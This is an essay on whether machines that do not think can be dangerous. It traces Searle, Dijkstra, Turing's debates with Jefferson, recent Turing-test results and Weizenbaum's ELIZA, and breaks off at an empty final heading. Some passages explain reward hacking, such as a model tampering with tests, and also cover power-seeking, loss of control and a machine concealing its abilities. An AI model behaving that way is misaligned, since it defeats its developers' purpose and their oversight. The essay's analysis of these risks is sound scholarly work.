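# Can machines that do not think be dangerous? Humanist accounts of thinking and the fear of AI

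## What "thinking" and "dangerous" mean in this dispute

People have argued about whether machines can think since the first electronic computers, and have worried for nearly as long that such machines might become dangerous. Many writers assume that answering one question also answers the other. This assumption is common among writers with a humanist account of thinking, which holds that human thought has a standing that no machine's output shares. Most of these writers agree that machines do not think, but they draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

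A chess game can illustrate the disagreement. Two people watch a program beat a grandmaster, as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both say the program does not "really" think, because it has no idea that it is playing a game and takes no pleasure in winning. One adds that a far more capable program would be no threat either, since there would still be no one inside it to want anything. The other says that if a program can win at chess without thinking, it might also win at more important things without thinking.

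The philosopher John Searle and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard took these two sides in 2014. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle as accepting that a chess computer can be unconscious. But Searle argued that a malicious superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would have to be conscious, because its malice would have to be real and real malice requires consciousness. Hibbard replied that the danger lies in what a machine does and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant.

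### Four senses of "thinking"

The two chess watchers may be denying different things. *Thinking as performance* is doing what would count as thinking if a person did it, judged by results alone. A satnav that finds a way round a closed bridge thinks in this sense. Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence relied on this sense. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* quotes his view that the question "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

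*Thinking as understanding* means having states that are about something and grasping what one's words mean. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", though it has no special connection to intending. A soprano can learn a Czech aria by ear and sing every syllable correctly without knowing that her character is talking to the moon, which a Czech listener would understand.

*Thinking as experience* is conscious thought, which feels like something to whoever has it, as when a name is on the tip of one's tongue. *Thinking as judgement* is weighing meaning, purposes and responsibility, which humanist writers distinguish from calculation. A parent wondering whether a nine-year-old may walk to school alone can look up the distance and the accident figures, but still has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

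These often occur separately. The satnav performs but, as nearly everyone agrees, feels nothing. A dog probably feels something but cannot read a map. A six-year-old understands what people say to her, but no court would hold her to an adult's standard of judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports a common view that computer programs shuffle symbols without intentionality and without "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Someone could accept either of these denials and reject the other.

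Most of the dispute is about the difference between performance and understanding. If a woman translates the Norwegian word for pomegranate, her listeners take this as evidence that she knows some Norwegian. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) presents an argument between an "enthusiast", who takes the same output from a chatbot as the same evidence, and a "detractor", who thinks this misses the point. The detractor's strongest argument is that a forged copy of a baseball player's autograph, even one perfect down to the last molecule, is not his autograph, because he did not sign it.

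That is true of signatures, since what makes something a signature is who wrote it, but a correct proof is still correct when a forger copies it out. So the analogy is conclusive only for someone who already believes that understanding is more like a signature than a proof, which the enthusiast does not.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the book's website, they hold that once a system does well on tasks that were not in its training, asking whether it "really understands" starts to feel like a quibble over definitions. They treat whether a system has experiences as a separate question that is real and difficult. They guess that current systems probably do not, though they say they are less certain every year.

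### Submarines

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of the view that the word "think" does not matter. In his keynote address *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra (1984) said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the water whether or not we call that swimming. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to argue that a machine could predict and steer the world without consciousness, much as a submarine moves without strokes or kicks.

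The threats in Dijkstra's title were threats to his discipline, chiefly from a public and an industry that expected miracles of it, rather than dangers posed by machines. His submarine comparison also leaves out several things that people reasonably care about. People confide in chatbots, and someone who asks one about a failing marriage or a lump in the breast is counting on more than a good record with other people's questions. She is counting on it to grasp what is at stake and to notice if her case is unusual. If the advice turns out badly, somebody has to answer for it. A machine that cannot judge cannot do so, which leaves the people who built it, sold it or relied on it. People may also owe something to the machine, since a system that feels something would have a claim to decent treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to call that worry silly.

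Dijkstra thought that words could do harm. He repeated the submarine line a year later in *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk to philosophers about the habit of describing non-human things in terms of human thoughts, feelings or motives. He told them about a film of an amoeba dividing. When the last thread between the two halves snapped, a hundred scientists sighed with relief, as if the halves had wanted to be free of each other. He complained that once people describe a thing in human terms, they lose control over which human connotations come along. He also thought that people who talk about machines as though they were human begin to talk about humans as though they were machines, and that enthusiasts for computer-assisted teaching had reduced education to the training of reflexes.

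### Language models and agents

Most of the recent argument is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer starts with a network that has a vast number of adjustable connections and feeds it text with the next piece hidden. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the connections to make the actual one slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further with rewards based on people's ratings of its answers or, in mathematics and programming, on automatic checks. Many recent models also write a "chain of thought", which is text produced before the answer. The survey includes a riddle about coffee beans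 that a model without this step answers with "sugar cube", while a model that writes out its steps also tries a pencil and a candle before settling on the bean. The extra text can improve results, but it does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody runs it in a loop with tools. Software passes the model's output to a web browser or a command line, feeds the result back as new text, and repeats this until the task is done or somebody stops it. Through these tools, the model's output changes files, sends messages and buys things.

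### Four routes to harm

"Dangerous", like "thinking", has several senses that need to be distinguished. *Harm by malfunction* occurs when a machine does something its makers did not intend, with no planning on its part. A lift door with a broken sensor can close on a passenger's arm, which requires no thinking in any sense. For language models, the safety report gives the examples of invented information, faulty code and misleading advice. It rates agents as the greater hazard because people have less chance to intervene.

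*Harm by misuse* is harm that people do using a machine. It requires only that the machine perform well. Working malware is useful to a criminal whether or not the model that wrote it understands what malware is, and the intention that makes the act a crime is the criminal's. Machines' performance is already considerable. According to the safety report, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

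*Harm by misplaced trust* comes from people believing that a machine understands, or handing it decisions it is unfit to make. The machine's lack of thought is part of the cause, because the trust would not be misplaced if the machine had the understanding or judgement its users credit it with. But lack of thought is not enough to cause this harm, since a pocket calculator understands nothing and people are right to rely on it for sums. The harm arises when a task needs understanding or judgement and the machine's fluency hides that it lacks them. The safety report describes early evidence of "automation bias", a tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

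*Harm by goal pursuit* comes from a system that selects effective means to an objective, including means its makers would have forbidden. A small version is already known as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure in a way that defeats the task's purpose. For example, if a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model can earn the reward by writing correct code or by tampering with the tests. Training strengthens whichever behavior earned the reward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming and treats it as one form of misalignment, its term for systems that pursue outcomes at odds with what people wanted.

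Pursuing a goal plainly requires performance, and a lot of it if the harm is to be large. Searle and Hibbard disagree about whether it requires anything more. *Resources for Chapter 3*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, defines "wanting" without reference to feeling. A system "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. Chess programs do this within a game. Anyone who holds that such steering requires real motives has to explain why chess programs can do it, or why chess is a special case.

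Another objection concerns AI's competence rather than its motives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) credits today's programs with remarkable intelligence, but argues that the standard case for AI as a threat to human existence fails because of the "frame problem", which is roughly the difficulty of getting a computation to identify which of the endless facts about an open world are relevant to its task. This objection is much easier to test than Searle's. It becomes weaker if agents steadily improve at long, messy tasks in unfamiliar settings, whereas no test score could show that a machine has real malice.

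Performance does not guarantee harm either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility, because staying in operation and gaining resources can help a system achieve an objective unrelated to power. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. A system's effects also depend on the actions it can take, the people using it and the safeguards around it.

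These routes overlap. The safety report classifies "loss of control" as a malfunction, alongside invented facts. It uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The classification seems odd, because a model that tampers with its tests has done what its training rewarded and has not broken down the way a door sensor does.

### The positions

The main positions differ on whether machines can think and whether they are dangerous. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarizes Searle's conclusion that computers have no will and so pose no danger unless people misuse them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, feared what people would hand over to machines that cannot judge. The belief that machines will be dangerous because they think appears mostly in popular fiction,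 where, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe it, a machine becomes conscious and turns on its creators.

| Position | Sense of thinking at issue | Main harm expected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thought, so no threat of the machine's own | Experience, needed for a real motive | Misuse | Searle, as Levine summarises him |
| No thought, but equally dangerous | Experience, which the danger does not need | Goal pursuit | Hibbard |
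| Dangerous because there is no thought | Understanding and judgement | Misplaced trust | Weizenbaum |
| Dangerous because there is thought | Experience, including resentment or ambition | Goal pursuit out of hostility | The rebel machine of popular fiction |

A person can hold more than one of these views, worrying both about chatbots that give bad advice today and about agents that pursue goals tomorrow. But writers who seem to agree may still disagree about what the machine lacks. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, which assumes humanlike emotions. They also reject the picture of a machine that wipes people out without ever knowing that anybody minded. They argue that a system good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it would not care. Weizenbaum,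 by contrast, worried about machines that do not understand people.

### Who counts as a humanist

The word "humanist" covers traditions that share little except a high regard for human thought. Secular humanism bases ethics and human worth on reason and human welfare, without appeal to God. Most secular humanists accept that the brain is a physical organ, so they cannot argue that machines don't think because they lack a soul. They must either base the distinction on something else, perhaps a living body or a life shared with other people, or accept that a machine might one day think.

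Christian humanism starts from the belief that God made human beings in his own image. On the view that Catholic Insight sets out, being a person does not depend on passing tests. This protects infants and people with dementia, whom a standard based on performance might exclude. It also means that no future achievement could make a machine a person. The essay acknowledges that the view is hard to argue for, because its appreciation of what a person is has to be shown and cannot be put into propositions for an opponent.

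Criticism also comes from the humanities, where philosophers, historians and literary scholars, religious or not, defend interpretation and meaning against calculation. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), in the humanities journal The Hedgehog Review, is a small example. It offers readers Searle's reassurance as that of a specialist in consciousness and other concepts integral to being human.

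In all three traditions, the fear of harm often comes with a separate fear that human thought is not special after all. A perfectly safe machine that wrote great novels would be enough to raise it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering Searle, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote that Turing displaced humans from the centre of the world of information, as Copernicus had displaced them from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the biological kingdom and Freud from the centre of the realm of rationality. Catholic Insight's enthusiast makes the point more bluntly by listing areas where humans have lost ground, from chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to translation and songwriting. In 1989 Kasparov told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, and asked whether anyone could imagine one writing a novel or conducting the interview. He lost to Deep Blue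 eight years later, and language models now write novels and conduct interviews, though how well they do so is a matter of taste.

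## Geoffrey Jefferson against Alan Turing, 1949 to 1952

Geoffrey Jefferson was professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where engineers had recently built one of the first electronic computers and Alan Turing was writing programs for it. Newspapers called such machines "electronic brains". In June 1949 Jefferson gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons, which the *British Medical Journal* printed as *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He would not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had written it. Forty years later, Kasparov expressed a similar doubt that a machine could write a novel.

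Turing quoted this passage in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a very good statement of what he called the argument from consciousness. Jefferson had gone on to say that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. He thought it would be an easy trick for a machine to "artificially signal" such feelings. So he mainly demanded thinking as experience. He also demanded understanding, and said that a machine that used words without forming its own concepts would be only a cleverer parrot. When *The Times* asked Turing for his view, he said that he would not rule out even sonnets by machines, though another machine would be the best judge of them.

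René Descartes anticipated Jefferson's demand in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), which proposed two tests for telling a machine from a person. Descartes thought that a mechanical monkey could be indistinguishable from a real one, but that people could tell a mechanical man from a real man. The mechanical man might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. It also could not act as flexibly as a person. It might do some things better than anyone, but it would fail at others, because each kind of action would need its own arrangement of parts, while people can use reason in any situation.

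Both of these tests concern performance. Descartes believed that only a being with reason could pass them, so a machine that conversed sensibly about everything would have counted against him. Jefferson's demand is different. He cared why a machine wrote a poem, so a machine could write the best sonnet of the century and still fail. No future machine's performance could refute him, but this also limits what he can conclude. Braggoscope's *Artificial Intelligence* (2005), a programme note for a BBC discussion, summarises him as arguing that a mechanical mind could never rival human intelligence because it could never be conscious of what it did. The sonnet passage does not establish that, because rivalry depends on results, and a machine might get better results than people in business or war without feeling anything.

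### The Manchester seminar

Jefferson and Turing argued on 27 October 1949, in a philosophy seminar at Manchester. According to the rough notes, which Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson accepted that the respiratory system was mechanical but not that the mind was. Turing described how a machine that ran into a contradiction could go back over the steps that had led to it. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine and asked whether human beings do that kind of thing, and Turing replied, "Yes – mathematicians."

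The philosopher Dorothy Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied that when he adds up figures on a blackboard, he is conscious of the method he is using but not of the neural mechanism that carries it out. The same act can therefore have both a conscious and a mechanical description. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, objected that people can completely specify a machine but not a mind. Turing answered that nobody had specified the mind *yet*, and that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine.

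The seminar also discussed whether anyone could "put a purpose into a machine". Turing thought trial and error could do it if the machine also used combinations it had tried before. This exchange is much less famous than the sonnet but more relevant to danger. If a purpose in this thin sense is enough to keep a machine trying one route after another until it reaches a result, a machine without feelings could cause harm by pursuing a goal.

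### The imitation game

Turing's paper appeared in the journal *Mind* in October 1950. He thought that defining "machine" and "think" from ordinary usage would end in something like an opinion poll, so he proposed to replace the question of whether machines can think with one about a game.

At first, the game is played by a man and a woman in one room and an interrogator in another. They communicate by typed messages, so the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help, though if she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version that most people now call the Turing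 test, the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine.

The interrogator may raise any subject. In one of Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. In another, it takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, when the correct answer is 105721. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

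The game therefore measures resemblance to people, which Turing knew was narrower than intelligence. A machine might lose the game by doing something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but set it aside because he wanted success in the game to count in a machine's favour and did not need failure to count against it.

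Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also thought that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### Solipsism and the sonnet examination

Turing considered nine objections to his view, some of them odd. One was based on telepathy, which he took seriously enough to suggest putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". He gave two replies to Jefferson's objection.

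Turing wrote that, in its most extreme form, the argument from consciousness means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, one could know that another man thinks only by being him. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. People avoid arguing about it endlessly by following "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than become a solipsist.

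This argument works against anyone who demands certainty, but Jefferson had better grounds than politeness for believing in other people's minds. Other people have brains like his, as he knew from operating on them, and they grew up much as he did. A child who cries after falling over has not studied how other children cry. If somebody has built a machine to reproduce the signs of thought, those signs are weaker evidence of thought than they would be in a child. Jefferson could therefore consistently be confident about people and doubtful about machines. He would still need to tell Turing what evidence could change his mind.

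Turing's other reply is better. He pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game with a single witness when they use an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine on a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

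A machine that can defend its words against the alternatives has not chosen them by chance. A critic who still says that it knows nothing about sonnets has to explain what knowledge is missing and how a teacher would detect it in a student. Searle later tried to explain what is missing with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Turing therefore did answer Jefferson on understanding, though his answer is contested. Today's chatbots can pass an examination like this, but people who agree about the quality of the answers still disagree about whether the chatbots understand them.

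The examination does not test whether the machine feels anything. Nobody asks it whether it enjoyed writing the poem, and a "yes" would prove very little. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering the question in his paper. He could say so because he had already replaced Jefferson's question of whether a machine could feel with the question of whether it could play the game.

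### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Turing quotes her as saying that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is reassuring in a way that Jefferson's is not, though she was not writing about danger. If machines only carry out orders, people need to fear only breakdowns, bad orders and the people who give them.

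Turing replied that Lovelace had no reason to expect originality from the machines she knew of, but that this did not show that no machine could be original. He also doubted that people are original in the sense the objection requires, since anyone's new idea may have grown out of what they were taught. When critics said that a machine can never take us by surprise, he answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He thought people were plainly wrong to assume that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

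Turing expected critics to say that he had produced the surprise himself and that the machine deserved no credit. That objection is fair when the question is who deserves credit for a poem, but it matters much less for safety. If engineers cannot foresee what a machine will do with their instructions, they cannot promise that it will do no harm, even if every step follows from what they put in.

The last part of the paper makes this more pressing. Turing suggested that engineers program something like a child's mind and educate it, rather than program an adult mind. Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward signal, and less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal. He noted that this did not presuppose any feelings on the machine's part. He had taught one such machine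 a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought Lovelace's claim looked strange once machines could learn. Developers who train language models with rewards are in the position he described, and reward hacking is one of the things that surprise them.

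### The wish to be superior

Another objection on Turing's list, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was really a motive for denying that machines can think. It was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom say this openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. They would like humans to be superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily so, because then humans could never lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do.

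Turing connected this wish with the popularity of the theological objection, which holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and that God has given souls only to human beings. He answered that this seemed to limit God's power. An omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. Building such a machine would be no more irreverent than having children. This argument answers someone who says that God *could* not give a machine a soul, but not a believer who says only that God has not done so and shows no sign of intending to.

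Turing thought the "heads in the sand" objection too weak to need refuting, and suggested that its supporters needed consolation, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He was right to reject it, since a dreadful possibility may still be true. But a diagnosis of wishful thinking doesn't answer Jefferson's argument. Someone who badly wants a conclusion may also have good reasons for it, and those reasons still need an answer. Turing had motives too, since his own work was programming one of these machines.

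The worry behind the objection is also more reasonable than Turing's joke about souls suggests. Losing a "commanding position" can mean that humans are no longer the cleverest creatures on Earth, which would hurt their pride, or that they are no longer in charge. Turing soon raised both possibilities himself.

### Turing's warnings of 1951

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, Turing defended the description of computers as brains. The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018) notes that he returned to Lovelace there and expected programming to become more like teaching. Turing also said that speakers on the subject usually offered a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, but that he could offer none.

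Turing added that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which nobody worries about because it seems millions of years away. He thought the danger from machines was closer. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him calling it "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

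Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, another talk from about the same time, for a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He suggested that intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

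He added that Samuel Butler had described this in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* explains that the people of Butler's imaginary country had destroyed every machine invented in the previous 300 years. Butler had earlier suggested in a letter to a newspaper that machines might evolve consciousness and supplant human beings. Turing kept the idea that people would lose control to machines, but his forecast doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to feel the anger or disappointment on Jefferson's list.

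The example of the power switch separates the two fears. Turing thought people would feel humbled by a cleverer machine even if they could control it by turning it off whenever they liked. Such a machine could threaten human pride without threatening anyone's safety, so reassurance about one fear does not settle the other.

Turing did not explain why cleverer machines would take control. His "therefore" leaves a large gap in the argument, since many clever people work for less clever ones all their lives and never try to take over. Later writers such as Sienicki and Sienicki try to fill the gap by arguing that control over resources helps with almost any objective. Turing had part of that argument, having told the Manchester seminar that a machine could acquire a purpose by trial and error, but he did not complete it. It is also hard to tell how worried he was, because he spoke on the assumption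 that such machines were possible, and his tone was dry and in parts could fairly be called mocking.

### The 1952 broadcast

Jefferson and Turing met again on BBC radio in January 1952, with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Their discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), is the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence, though only the script survives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, about 100,000 people heard the broadcast.

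Turing began by saying that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for the speakers to agree on a definition. He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that they wanted to discuss from those that they did not, such as its having "the consistency of cold porridge". He described a version of the game in which a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions a witness that may be a machine or a man. The jury could ask anything, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but that it was near enough for their discussion.

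Later in the discussion Jefferson, drawing on his profession, described man as essentially a chemical machine, affected by hunger, tiredness and sexual urges. He thought that a machine without these was a poor likeness of a mind. Each man had a point. The consistency of the brain surely does not matter to whether a machine can do arithmetic or win a war, but hunger may well matter to whether anything can feel. Nobody in the studio could say which physical facts are relevant to feeling. Turing did suggest that machines might come to have emotions as a by-product of teaching, though a sceptic would reply that the machine had only learnt to signal them.

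Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, and Turing said at least 100 years. IEEE Spectrum treats this as proof that he never expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. But the two forecasts could both be right, because his 1950 forecast concerned an average interrogator who has five minutes and still identifies the machine correctly up to 70% of the time.

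Some listeners complained about the lack of a definition of thinking, which one called the God-given prerogative of man. Near the end, Jefferson said it would be fun one day to hear two machines discuss why human beings think that they think.

### Jones and Bergen's test of 2025

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a three-party Turing test. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, a judge exchanged text messages with two hidden participants at the same time, one a person and the other a machine. After five minutes the judge had to pick the person, so a judge who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

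Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the character, GPT-4.5 got 36%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, got 23%, and GPT-4o, also without the character, got 21%.

This fulfils Turing's forecast of 1950 about a quarter of a century late. He had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, and against GPT-4.5 they were right 27% of the time. His threshold was modest. Judges correctly identified ELIZA, a program that nobody now credits with understanding, in 77% of games, only seven percentage points above it. His estimate of the storage needed was less accurate. He thought that a billion binary digits would be enough, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has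 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at sixteen digits each need more than 6,000 times as much.

The drop from 73% to 36% suggests that much of the success came from a well-chosen persona. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones attributes the result to models' ability to show human tone, humour and fallibility when given the right prompts. Most judges made small talk, which is a poor way to test a machine's grasp of a sonnet. The result therefore leaves open Turing's harder forecast, which concerned a test with no questions barred.

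A test in another language gave a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final answers were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, with three undecided. The model met the researchers' preregistered criterion for passing, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges do somewhat better than chance.

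These results do not refute Jefferson or the people who still agree with him. He had already allowed that a machine might signal feelings it did not have, as a program does when it claims to be a shy young person. The results are a bigger problem for Descartes, at least for his language test, because he thought no machine could respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it. Turing's forecast about language has failed so far, since people who speak of machines thinking can still expect plenty of contradiction.

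The 2025 result bears more directly on misuse, because a program that can pass for a person for five minutes is useful to a swindler whether or not it feels anything. It is a poor guide to the loss of control that Turing warned of in 1951, because a machine that could outthink people would lose the imitation game if it revealed that ability, just as a machine that was too good at arithmetic would have lost it in 1950.

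## ELIZA and Joseph Weizenbaum's case against machine judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the oldest program in Jones and Bergen's test, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. He did not mean it to fool anyone for long. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked and printed its rules, hoping that readers would move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Many people still considered it intelligent, and their reactions turned him into one of the best-known critics of his own field.

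Jefferson refused to say that a machine thinks until it feels something, whereas Weizenbaum was willing to suppose that machines might become extremely intelligent. He still wanted to keep them out of the courtroom and the psychiatrist's office.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

A user of ELIZA typed a statement on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the computer typed a reply. ELIZA took its words from a "script", a separate list of keywords and rules that anyone could edit. Scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by repeating their statements back to them.

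Each keyword in a script has a rank and two kinds of rule. A decomposition rule is a pattern that cuts a sentence into numbered pieces. A reassembly rule is a stock sentence with a gap for one of the pieces. The program scans the user's statement for keywords and swaps certain words as it goes, so "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". It picks the highest-ranked keyword and tries its patterns in order until one fits. Then it fills the gap in the next stock sentence for that pattern and prints the result.

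In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user types "It's true. I am unhappy". "It's true" contains no keywords from the script, so the program deletes those words when it reaches the full stop. The remaining text has two keywords, "I" and "am", both of the lowest rank, and the program chooses "I" because it comes first. Its word swaps turn the text into "you are unhappy".

The first pattern for "I" requires "want" or "need" straight after "you", so it fails. The second fits because it requires "you are", then any number of words or none, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The program already used this pattern's first stock sentence, "I am sorry to hear you are" followed by the matching word, to answer the user's previous statement, about being depressed. It therefore prints the next one, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy".

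The reply sounds attentive, but none of these steps depends on what unhappiness is. If the user had typed "I am never sad" at the start of a conversation, the program would have replied that it was sorry to hear she was sad, because the same pattern allows any words between "are" and "sad".

Ranking keywords makes ELIZA's replies seem shrewder. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum had noticed that people who talk about everybody often have a specific person in mind. He conceded that his script therefore contained some hypotheses about the world, though the insight was his and the program only looked up the word.

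The most impressive reply in the sample conversation comes at the end. The user, who has been talking about her father, types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had stored her earlier remark about "my boyfriend", with a stock phrase in front, to use when it found no keyword in the input. A therapist who asked the same question would seem to have spotted a connection between two men in her life.

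### The reactions to ELIZA

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can act as though he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies the knowledge and insight and then credits the other party with them. People now call the tendency to credit computers in this way the ELIZA effect.

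Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also noted that people were starting to base important decisions on computer output, and that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgement. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote, but he said little more about it at the time.

Three reactions alarmed Weizenbaum more as the program became known. One was that people confided in it, the subject of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested storing the conversations to read later, people accused him of spying. He took all this as evidence of delusion, but it may not have been, since people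 also want to be alone when they write a diary, and nobody thinks a diary understands them. It did show that knowing how the program worked did not stop people from confiding in it.

The second reaction came from psychiatrists. *More from point of inflection* (2021), a blog post, quotes Weizenbaum's recollection that some practising psychiatrists seriously believed the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. In 1966, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. The proposal was appealing because hospitals were short of therapists. Weizenbaum had assumed that helping people with their emotional problems required sharing in their experience of them.

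The third reaction was technical. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that many people took ELIZA for a general solution to getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum thought it solved a limited problem, and he thought no general solution was possible because everyday talk depends so heavily on context.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. On this view, someone who objects to a computer therapist has to say how much understanding therapy needs and why a computer could not have that much.

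### Judgement and calculation

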